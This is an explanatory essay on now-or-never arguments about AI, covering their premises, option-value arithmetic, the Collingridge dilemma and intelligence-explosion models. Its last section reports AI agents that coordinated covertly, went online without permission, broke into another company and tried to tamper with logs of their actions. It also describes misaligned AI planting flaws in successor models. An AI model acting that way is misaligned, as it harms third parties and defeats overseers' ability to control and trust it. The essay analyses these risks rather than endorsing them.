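# Now-or-never arguments about AI: how safety advocates, accelerationists, investors and vendors use them, and how to test them

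## What a closing-window argument claims and who makes it

People make a closing-window argument when they claim that one should act now because the chance to act well is shrinking. The strongest kind is the now-or-never argument, that the chance will vanish for good. People have long argued this way about wars, harvests and house prices. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), people with opposing goals make such arguments about the same few years.

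In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urge governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven speed-up that packs years of AI progress into months or less. They warn that once one begins, "the window for action may close" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued for speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), declaring that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought money from investors with a pitch deck that said whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (reproduced in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice to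 businesses, told software executives that they had a "crucial three- to six-month window" to settle their strategy for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument rests on five premises:

1. Acting now can gain or prevent something.
2. The chance to do so shrinks or ends by some time, through a process that one can name.
3. The chance does not come back.
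4. The proposed action uses the chance.
5. What waiting would teach is worth less than what waiting would lose.

A medical case from the philosopher Elliot Porter contains all five premises. *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency* (Porter, 2024) describes a patient with progressive nerve damage whose doctor thinks a certain drug would halt it. A test to confirm this takes a day. The drug needs four to ten days to work, and nobody can predict which patients will respond quickly. Each day makes more of the damage permanent, and the drug's side effects are milder than serious nerve damage. So there is something to save (premise 1), the disease is destroying it (premise 2), dead nerves do not recover (premise 3), the drug probably works (premise 4), and waiting a day for more certainty may do more harm than good (premise 5).

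The closing mechanism is the process in premise 2, such as a rival's growing lead, an event that is hard to reverse, or a seller's deadline. If someone gives a date but no mechanism, the listener has nothing to check. If the mechanism does not operate, the result is a false alarm, meaning a warning or deadline that passes without the predicted loss.

Premise 3 comes in degrees, because "irreversible" can mean anything from very hard to impossible to undo later. A now-or-never argument requires that undoing be impossible or nearly impossible, while a weaker closing-window argument requires only that the chance get smaller or harder to take.

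Premise 4 has to stand separately because someone can easily be right about the window and wrong about the remedy. If the doctor prescribes the wrong drug, the patient is still declining and the drug won't help. Similarly, two people who agree that the next few years of AI matter enormously can recommend opposite policies, so their agreement doesn't support either one.

Premise 5 weighs the losses from waiting against option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Porter doubts that the two can be measured on the same scale, because certainty and working nerves are different kinds of value. That objection seems too strong if it rules out any comparison, since much of the test's benefit is also to the patient's health. If the drug is wrong for this patient, the test spares them the side effects and points the doctor towards another treatment. But Porter is right that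 the doctor's comfort in being sure should not count for much.

There may also be an option between acting and waiting. The doctor could start the drug today, run the test at the same time, and stop if the result is negative. This is a reversible first step, a small action that preserves the chance to act without committing anyone to the full proposal. Much of what Chan and colleagues ask for is of this kind. They want AI companies to report how much of their research they have automated, and those reports would help people judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

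Scholars of rhetoric described part of this form well before the present debate. J. Robert Cox called it the "locus of the irreparable". In *From Awareness to Action*, Besel applies Cox's idea to a mural about climate change, which he reads as an appeal to something unique, precarious and timely. Precariousness corresponds roughly to premise 2 and uniqueness to premise 3, because nothing can replace a unique thing once it has gone. A viewer can accept that all three words fit the climate and still need premises 4 and 5 to know which climate policy to support.

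### Importance and urgency

How much is at stake is separate from whether it makes a difference to act now rather than later. Porter illustrates this with examples. Brain tissue always needs oxygen, but a nurse's reasons to perform CPR become more urgent the longer the patient's blood has stopped flowing. When a school postpones a test, students have the same reasons to study, but those reasons become less urgent. A student who hasn't heard about the postponement still feels the old pressure, so how urgent something feels can differ from how urgent it is.

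The same split runs through longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a leading moral priority. Todd's *The emerging school of patient longtermism* says that patient longtermists accept that humanity may face serious threats, but doubt that today's threats are more pressing than later ones and expect the crucial moment to lie ahead. The EA Forum's *Urgent Longtermism* says that urgent longtermists think now is an unusually good time to have an outsized effect on the future. The two camps can agree entirely about how much the future matters, but they disagree about leverage, meaning how much a given effort changes the outcome at a given time.

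A later threat can be more urgent than a sooner one, because what matters is the last date on which useful work can begin, and that may fall long before the threat arrives. If a danger is thirty years off and takes thirty years to prevent, the window for preventing it is closing today, but a danger five years off that takes one year to prevent leaves four years to spare. In *Urgency in the ITN framework*, a forum user imagines two events that could each extinguish humanity and suggests that the one likely to come earlier should get more resources, other things equal, which will often be right.

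Porter argues that urgency is worth nothing without importance, because a shrinking chance gives nobody a reason to act unless the thing at stake matters. Anyone who has bought something under pressure from a pushy salesman knows this. Books on time management do describe some tasks as urgent but unimportant. Porter considers this disagreement mostly verbal, because such tasks feel urgent when a deadline is near, but a sensible person drops them.

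Porter argues that an urgent consideration does more than set a deadline, because it forbids further deliberation. In Porter's version of Hamlet, the prince has good reason to overthrow his uncle, and a Norwegian invasion makes it urgent. He does eventually overthrow him, but he broods for so long that many more lives are lost in repelling the invasion. He did the right thing but still deserves criticism for continuing to deliberate when he should have stopped.

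If Porter is right, a person who calls a matter urgent is asking others to act and to stop considering objections. People should do both if the matter really is urgent, but if it isn't, they will have given up the deliberation that would have shown them so. The claim of urgency therefore needs its own support first, particularly for premises 2 and 5.

### Steady costs, closing windows and who fixes the date

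A dripping tap wastes about the same amount of water every day. The owner has a reason to fix it soon, but a repair next month will work as well as a repair today. Delay causes a steady loss, a week's worth of water for each week. A dream job advertised for one week, which is close to another of Porter's examples, has a closing window, because an application on the eighth day gets nothing. Waiting a week to apply may lose the applicant nothing or the whole opportunity, depending on when the wait begins.

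Andreessen's claim about lives seems to describe a loss that grows steadily with delay. If a cure comes a year late, people die during that year, but the cure still comes. For a patient who will die within the year, though, the window does close, so whether there is a closing window depends on whose chance is being counted. A government weighing a short delay for safety testing faces a loss that grows each day, but unless some further mechanism is at work, there is no date after which the benefits of AI are gone.

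When a window has a closing date, the date depends either on events nobody controls or on someone's decision. A gardener who leaves tomatoes on the vine loses them at the first frost, which nobody can delay. By contrast, Anthropic (2025) offered individual subscribers double their usual limits from December 25 to December 31, and it could have chosen other dates.

A deadline that people set can still be binding. Anyone who files a tax return late pays the penalty, even though officials picked the date. It matters who can move such a deadline and how hard that would be for them. A shop can usually extend a sale easily, whereas a legislature may need months to change a filing date.

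Competition is a mixed case. No single person decides when a rival will be too far ahead to catch, but the date depends on what many people choose to do, including those who hear the warning and speed up. Gartner's window of three to six months is supposed to reflect this kind of competition. The firm's stated reason is that the industry has reached an "inflection point", which does not explain why the window is three to six months rather than eighteen.

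### Who the four groups are

A safety advocate is someone who argues for slowing, restricting or preparing for advanced AI because of its dangers. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, use the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established research organisation, as their example. MIRI's staff expect that an AI more capable than humans would pursue its own goals and wipe out humanity, and they want governments to agree on a halt or strict limits, with an "off switch". Chan and colleagues make milder requests, asking policymakers to gain visibility into automated AI research, develop ways to steer an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. Safety advocates gain influence, and often money, if the public believes them. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that predictions of AI catastrophe shape funding within effective altruism, a movement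 that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and that prominent writers on the danger favour expert-led governance.

Accelerationists argue that developers should build AI faster, or that slowing it does more harm than good. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that more technology can solve any material problem and that regulators mainly stand in the way. Others want speed to secure a lead over a rival country. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". If people believe them, accelerationists get lighter rules and more public support for building, which can also mean higher returns for a venture capitalist with stakes in technology companies.

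Investors here include the people who put money into AI and the people who raise it. A founder wants a commitment in this funding round, and an investor who thinks the leaders will soon be out of reach will accept a higher price to get in. Earlier shareholders also gain when later investors hurry to buy.

Vendors sell AI products or advice about them, and they want readers to buy something or at least agree to a meeting. Gartner's announcement of the three- to six-month window ends by directing readers to its reports and conferences. Workpath, a software company, then took up the same window in *Why your enterprise must embrace AI agents now*. Gartner had addressed executives at software firms, but Workpath extends the lesson to mid-sized and large enterprises in general and describes how platforms like its own can help them.

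Oldenburg and Papyshev also study critical AI scholars, who call AI an urgent problem but belong to none of these groups. These scholars point to surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias that already exist. Their argument is mostly about continuing harm, and it does not require a moment after which action becomes useless.

The four groups start from different views of what AI will do. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of such an AI and dies out or never regains its position. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks without overturning the economy or the balance of power. Either dominance or extinction could close a window for good. Someone who holds the replacement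 doctrine can still believe in deadlines, but only ordinary ones, such as a market filling up or a skill losing its value.

### Overlapping groups and interested parties

The four groups are roles, and one organisation can play several of them. Anthropic, for example, warned in the prospectus for its share sale, published on October 26, 2026, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing of its rival SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The founders present the share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers.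 Ortutay also reports that the company courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety. Anthropic has used a closing-window argument to raise money and a limited-time offer to sell subscriptions.

The intelligence explosion paper has a similar mix of authors. They include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

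None of this refutes what they claim. A doctor who owns shares in a drug's maker has a motive to prescribe it early, but the patient's nerves die at the same rate regardless. The shares are a reason for the patient to rely less on the doctor's word alone and to want the test result, or a second opinion if there is time for one.

A speaker's interests can also conflict. The law requires a company to list its risks before it sells shares, so a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity, and it gives the company some protection if investors later complain. The company employees among Chan's co-authors suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting by firms like their own, which would burden those firms, although large companies can usually comply more easily than small competitors. Safety advocates, accelerationists, investors and vendors all gain when people believe them,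 but discounting their claims for that reason doesn't help a listener judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely or whether a company that falls behind can catch up.

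## When acting now beats waiting: the arithmetic

Premise 5 of a closing-window argument compares what we would learn by waiting with what we would lose. Economists who study factories, forests and pollution have worked out how to quantify both, and they find that an action can have a positive expected value and still be worth postponing.

### Why a profitable investment may be worth postponing

Business schools usually teach students to invest in a project if its expected returns, discounted to today's money, at least cover its cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses an imaginary widget factory to show why following this rule can be a mistake.

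Suppose a factory costs $800, makes one widget a year forever and costs nothing to run. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chance, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so a firm that builds now gains $300 on average. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, half the time it builds nothing, and the other half it gets a factory worth about twice what it cost. Waiting is worth $386 on average in today's money, so the firm should wait.

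The extra $86 comes from being able to decide against building if the price falls to $50. The factory would then be worth only $550, and a firm that had already built it couldn't get its $800 back because nobody else has much use for a widget factory. This is option value, and it depends on the firm still being able to build next year. Pindyck points out that if the firm had to build today or never, it should build today. So a firm persuaded that it can't build later would build today instead of waiting, even though the factory, the price and the odds are the same.

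A firm that waits also gives up the first year's sales. If the factory cost less than $642, that loss would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the firm should build at once. The risk of losing its place to a competitor can also justify building now. With Pindyck's original numbers, a chance of more than about 22% that a competitor takes the whole market during the year would be enough.

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied a more realistic case, in which a project's value and cost keep changing at random and the firm can invest whenever it likes. They found that, on reasonable assumptions, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook, *Investment Under Uncertainty*, brought this approach to a wider audience.

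Environmental economists had reached a similar idea earlier. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considered wilderness that people could develop but never restore. If people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth to them, they have an extra reason to leave it alone for now. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) discussed a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. The average leaves out their chance to learn more and change their minds.

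According to the OECD, this kind of value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. People who argue for delay often forget the opportunity to learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But sometimes information arrives only if someone acts. If a drug company leaves a new drug untested for five years, it will know no more about whether the drug works.

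### A worked example

Suppose an irreversible action costs 100 and pays either 300 or nothing, with equal chance. Acting now is worth half of 300, minus 100, which is 50.

Now suppose that waiting would reveal which it is. If the action would pay nothing, we skip it and lose nothing. If it would pay 300, we take it and gain 200. Waiting would therefore be worth 100 on average if the chance to act were sure to last. If the chance survives only with probability *s*, waiting is worth 100*s*. Acting now is worth 50 on average, so it is better only if *s* is below one half. Even a 40% risk of losing the chance forever would not justify acting now.

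In general, acting now beats waiting if

*s* < (*pV* − *C*) / (*p*(*V* − *C*))

where

- *s* is the probability that the chance survives the wait,
- *p* is the probability that the action pays off,
- *V* is what it pays if it does, which must be more than it costs,
- *C* is what the action costs, which we can't recover.

If *pV* is less than *C*, the right-hand side is negative and no value of *s* can satisfy the condition, so an approaching deadline can't make a bad bet worth taking.

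We can also write the condition as (1 − *s*)*p*(*V* − *C*) > (1 − *p*)*C*. The left side is the gain we expect to lose by waiting, and the right side is the money we expect to waste by acting before we know. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the same rule for investment in general, which is that a firm should go ahead only if it would lose more by waiting than the information is worth.

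The case for acting now is stronger when the action is more likely to work or the payoff is larger. If the action is 90% likely to work, we have little left to learn by waiting, and we should act now unless the opportunity is at least 94% likely to survive the wait. If the odds stay at 50% but the payoff is 3,000 instead of 300, the threshold is about 97%. When the stakes are enormous and the action requires little, a small risk of being too late is enough to justify acting now, which helps explain why people who think AI could kill everyone may want to act on quite weak evidence that a window is closing.

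But the loss from acting has to be small compared with the loss it might prevent. If the loss from acting also rises tenfold, to 1,000, the threshold returns to one half. A safety advocate who proposes stopping AI development for decades, or an accelerationist who proposes abandoning safety testing, has to count what the proposal might destroy as well as the enormous loss it might prevent.

The example favors waiting because it assumes that we learn everything by doing so. If we have only an even chance of learning the answer, and otherwise face the same bet as before, waiting is worth 75*s* and the threshold for *s* rises to two thirds. If we learn nothing by waiting, any risk of losing the chance is a reason to act at once. Delay may also shrink the payoff. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models this loss for people alive today.

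How much we would learn by waiting depends on what we need to know before acting. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord expects experts to stay uncertain about when AI will transform the world until the change is upon them, when only crude responses will be left. He seems right about the date. But a government deciding on a particular law has other questions, such as whether inspectors could detect violations, and a few months of trials might answer those.

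### The option between now and never

Another option is a reversible first step, which costs 20 and is certain to keep the chance open while we find out whether the action would pay off. We spend the 20 in every case and go on to gain 200 half the time, so this plan is worth 80.

| Probability that the chance survives without help | Act now | Wait | Take the first step, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
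| 90% | 50 | 90 | 80 |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| 30% | 50 | 30 | 80 |

In this example, taking the first step always beats acting now, and it beats waiting unless the opportunity is more than 80% likely to survive without help. In the bottom row, someone who compares only acting and waiting will correctly conclude that acting is better, but will miss that the first step is better still. This is the usual problem with "now or never" arguments. Even if waiting is a mistake, it doesn't follow that we should do the whole thing today.

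The first step beats acting now if it has a more than 70% chance of keeping the opportunity open. A perfect first step could cost anything less than 50 and still be worth taking instead of the full action, because we expect to waste 50 by acting without more information.

Biologists took a step like this in the 1970s. They had begun to combine DNA from different organisms, and some experts feared the modified organisms could spread catastrophically. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, recounts that the researchers observed a moratorium while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under stricter laboratory rules. The pause delayed their work somewhat, but it didn't commit anyone to a permanent ban. It was relatively easy to arrange because the researchers were few and well connected, and public agencies paid for much of the work.

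Sometimes no such step exists. Some actions, such as building a bridge, are useless if only partly done. In other cases, a small step doesn't stop the opportunity from closing. Pindyck mentions a market with room for only one firm. A firm that expects a competitor there can't hold its place by commissioning a study. In Pindyck's other example, a mineral lease about to expire, the firm may be able to buy time, since the landowner might sell it another year.

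A first step can also shorten the time left to act. A government that announces a six-month review of whether to ban a chip's export gives foreign buyers six months to stock up. And some steps are harder to reverse than they look. A temporary agency, for example, soon has staff and clients who want it to be permanent. Anyone who says it's now or never is claiming that some problem like these rules out every smaller step, and needs to say what that problem is.

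### When waiting is irreversible too

So far, we have treated only acting as irreversible. In climate policy, both acting and waiting can be hard to undo. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. But if it waits, some of the pollution will stay in the air or the lakes for a long time. Economists call these opposing irreversibilities, because the sunk cost is a reason to wait and the lasting damage is a reason to act.

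In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) works through an invented case. A policy costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and eliminates 300,000 tons of pollution a year. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it remains in the environment. In ten years, society will learn whether the annual damage per ton from then on is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. The interest rate is 4%, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears each year.

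Adopting this policy today is $0.5 billion better than never adopting it. But waiting ten years, and adopting it only if the damage proves to be high, would save an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and allow an expected $1.243 billion of extra damage, so waiting is better by $87 million. If only 1% of the pollution disappeared each year and nothing else changed, the extra damage would be $1.492 billion, and acting now would be better by $162 million. Pindyck puts the natural removal rate for greenhouse gases closer to 0.5%, which would favour acting now by about $330 million if everything else stayed the same.

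Pindyck then makes the damage more uncertain. It will be either nothing or $40 a ton, which leaves the average at $20. Waiting becomes better by $506 million, even though the worst case is now worse. Even at the 1% removal rate, it is better by $341 million. This happens because society will adopt the policy in year ten anyway if the damage is high. After that date, waiting makes a difference only if the damage is low, in which case it saves society $2 billion.

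This result depends on the policy working as well in year ten as it does today. Pindyck's example also assumes that damage rises in a straight line with the amount of pollution, with no point at which a lake dies or an ice sheet collapses. A person who makes a now-or-never argument denies these assumptions. If the chance to prevent the high damage might be gone by year ten, the worst case has to count in today's decision, and greater uncertainty may well be a reason to hurry. So "we don't know how bad it will be" isn't enough to support either side unless we also consider whether the remedy will still work once we do know.

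Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the same tension between emitting less today in case the damage proves permanent and investing less today in equipment for cutting emissions in case it proves useless. According to *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003), any chance of hitting the climate's irreversibility makes early action more valuable, while the irreversibility of investment in cutting emissions makes it less valuable. Economists who model both effects have disagreed about which is larger. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, suggest watching two thresholds, one environmental and one economic, rather than a single point of no return.

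Pindyck also considers a policy that society can partly reverse, recovering some of its cost. This makes early adoption easier to justify, because less of the money is sunk. Firms that expect a repeal would put off some of their spending, so more of the cost would be recoverable, but I would add that putting off the purchase of equipment also delays the cut in pollution.

In AI too, both acting and waiting can close off options. If a government shuts down a research programme, the staff disperse and may never reassemble. If it does nothing and a company publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall all the copies. Safety advocates and accelerationists can each describe their proposal as the one that keeps options open, and each will be right about some options.

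### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology and society, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its direction, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

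The dilemma doesn't establish that we should regulate early, though people often cite it as a reason to. Collingridge claims that control gets more expensive, not that it becomes impossible. In the worked example, if the chance to act were certain to remain after the wait, the cost could rise from 100 to almost 200 before waiting became worse than acting now. More generally, waiting is better as long as the later cost stays below *C*/*p*. If we are already 90% sure that the action will pay off, though, a cost increase of just over 11% is enough to make waiting a mistake.

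A technology becomes harder to control partly because people build their lives and businesses around it. Collingridge also blamed experts who defend the technology they work on, competition that narrows the range of options, and projects that are very large and slow to build. In one of his examples, energy planners expect demand to grow, so they build more power stations. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, so the forecast has come true by the time anyone questions it, and the planners conclude that they were right.

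Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to find and cheap to correct, rather than try harder to predict the future. Such technologies have low fixed costs and small units, and several alternatives are in use at once. This makes reversible first steps available in advance. It is good advice for anyone who can choose. But as Genus and Stirling note, he said little about how the people affected by a technology could gain any influence over it. He also thought that competition between firms or countries was one of the things that make correction difficult.

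*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience refutes the extreme version of the dilemma. A new technology may do harm in familiar ways. Nobody needed to foresee the car's whole history to understand what its exhaust would do to the air, and regulators eventually cleaned cars up, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Engineers couldn't predict every accident in nuclear power and aviation, but strict precautions took hold because there were few operators and people feared disaster.

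The article places AI in a more difficult category, alongside nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each of these names covers so many different activities that a rule aimed at the whole field is likely to restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. The article also concedes that cleaning up afterwards works only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly or change irreversibly. Controlling car emissions late worked because smog clears when the emissions stop. That record is reassuring about reversible AI harms, such as those from a badly designed product that a company can withdraw, but we can learn very little from it about permanent ones.

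### Which kinds of work to do early

Preparing for a danger involves many kinds of work, and the best time to act may differ for each. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) considers this for work on existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The closer a threat is, the better people can see what would help. Someone who spends a decade making one type of AI safer may find out that a different type was the real danger, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more the later it comes.

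Other things often aren't equal, and Ord describes several kinds of work that are worth more early:

- **Course setting** means working out which direction to go in and changing to it. The longer a movement trains people for the wrong task, the more it wastes.
- **Self-improvement** includes education and better management. A person who is going to get a degree should usually get it near the start of a career, to have longer to use it.
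- **Growth** means using work now to obtain more work later, by raising money or recruiting people. Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though growing too fast may change the movement's values or make it collapse.
- **Work that must be done in sequence** has to begin early enough to finish. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

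Ord is least sure about the last of these, because the business examples he knows of suggest a head start of a couple of years at most. He guesses that specific research done now could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times the value. If both guesses are right, two people who work equally hard in the same year could differ a hundredfold in what they achieve. These figures are all guesses, and people who run movements benefit if others believe the hundred hours in particular. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Money and skilled people are useful against whichever danger turns out to be real, so a wrong forecast wastes less of them than of research on a specific danger.

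Some direct research is still worth doing early. It can show whether a danger is credible, and it gives a new field results to show funders and other academics. Ord later added another reason, credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt, which is that early research is a hedge against the danger coming sooner than expected. If it does, few people will have worked on it by then, so each hour of work will have made more difference.

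Ord wrote the 2014 essay when surveyed experts gave a median date of about 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI, which left 25 to 35 years to prepare. In *Broad Timelines*, his own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 years to 100. By his earlier reasoning, the shorter wait should make direct work more attractive. But he warns against abandoning all slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within that time at about one in five. The book would then keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, and writing it would still be the best option for many authors.

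AI itself may change what is worth doing early. *Which questions can't we punt?* argues that researchers on AI strategy should postpone questions that much more capable AI could answer for them later, such as how to divide up resources in space. The paper's guess is that the capacity for such research will be a hundred times greater in about five years, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15 years. It recommends that researchers concentrate on what people need to know before then, and give the postponed questions only a quick first look in case AI never becomes able to help.

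In a reply printed with *Which questions can't we punt?*, a reader accepts the reasoning but thinks it justifies less postponement. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, work on that question today loses about half its value. But one project is often more than twice as good as another, so a project that AI might make unnecessary may still be the better choice. At a 90% chance, the value falls about tenfold, which would usually be enough to justify postponing the work. The two sides disagree about how often anyone could be that confident.

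Another reader points out that thinking is unusually easy to postpone. A system for detecting new diseases needs laboratories, equipment and trained staff, and a political coalition needs its members to build trust. Better AI might produce an excellent plan for either in an afternoon, but carrying it out would still take years. For preparations like these, it is useful to compare the time they take with the time left, which is the idea behind Mosca's inequality, a rule from cryptography.

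## Windows that close because control over AI is lost

How long we have to prepare for a danger depends on what will end the chance to prepare. Safety advocates fear above all that people will lose control, either to AI systems or to a small group that commands them. They think the chance to prevent this could end because AI research speeds up, early decisions become permanent, or politicians lose interest.

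### A feedback loop in AI research

Chan and colleagues explain how an intelligence explosion could come from software alone. As AI systems take over more AI research, they in effect enlarge the research staff, which can then build better AI systems and grow again. Engineers have long used better chips to design better chips, but a new generation of chips takes years to manufacture, while a company can put an improved AI model to work almost immediately.

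The staff could be equivalent to about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and in one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be optimistic.

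Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when the research staff doubles once. The paper's model assumes that AI does all the research, so the staff grows in step with software quality, *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), where

- λ measures how much extra research labour helps,
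- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves,
- *r* is λ/β.

If *r* is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is higher, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is lower, each takes more.

Ho and Whitfill, whose work the paper relies on, estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each further doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By then a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But if λ were low enough to make *r* 0.8, and nothing else changed, nine doublings would take more than six years. The data don't rule this out, because in two of the three areas the 90% range for *r* extends below 1.

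The estimates may also be biased. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the apparent return to research may come from hardware, in which case the true *r* is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and counting those would raise *r*.

The paper describes four frictions, one of which, diminishing returns, is already included in *r*. Another is a shortage of computing power or data. If researchers need ever larger experiments to test ideas for ever larger models, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion. Nobody has published enough data to settle whether they need such experiments. A third friction is that some tasks may resist automation and hold up everything else. The fourth is the time some work takes. A training run can last three months or more, and even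 a staff of millions would have to wait for it, though they could improve the existing model in the meantime.

Companies have already automated part of this work. Anthropic reports that AI completed 1% of its research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues think the gains are not yet large enough to start an explosion but are probably getting close.

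They also mention a date, mid-2028, which they tentatively extrapolate from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. The length of task that AI can handle doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete projects that would take a human expert several months. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, not of when the loop will take off or the window will close.

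The window would close for good only if people lost the power to correct mistakes. Speed alone would make AI harder to govern, but a legislature whose new law was out of date on the day it passed could still pass another. Chan and colleagues describe two ways that power could be lost. As people do less of the research, they could lose the skill and the opportunity to notice faults, and an AI with goals its makers didn't intend could plant flaws in its successors. Alternatively, one state or company could become so much more capable than everyone else that courts, rivals and voters could no longer restrain it.

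AI has gotten out of bounds on a small scale. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions, but investigators were still able to reconstruct what happened. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can get past the barriers around them, but only weak evidence that people would be unable to regain control.

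Chan and colleagues have reason to write that the window "may" close. They point out that AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does in general, which would give society time to respond, and that it might also speed up safety research.

### What we can't leave to later AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate how hard it would be to make decisions at that pace, they imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that having only a day to decide would have led to a much riskier choice.

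Many people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, think the only urgent problem is getting it to do what people intend. In their view, an AI that does this can solve the other problems, which won't matter if we fail. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait for better AI. But waiting works only if the AI arrives before the problem does and people can still act on its advice.

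Some opportunities close early. The paper proposes spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries so that no single group can control advanced AI. It is easier to influence where a company puts a data centre before construction starts. Early decisions also set precedents. Protocols and laws from the internet's first decades still shape it today, and the first rules on who is liable for an AI agent's actions could last as long. New institutions, such as the disease-detection systems and coalitions mentioned earlier, take years to set up.

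Their most interesting reason concerns what philosophers call a veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. As long as no company or country knows that it will come out ahead, each has a reason to agree to share power. Once one of them is clearly winning, it has much less reason to. The owner of the widget factory benefited from waiting to learn next year's price, but here learning who will win closes the window for an agreement.

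Most countries already know that they won't be first in the AI race, and they have little to offer the leaders in return for a share. The United States and China still have enough doubt about who will be first to have something to bargain over. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

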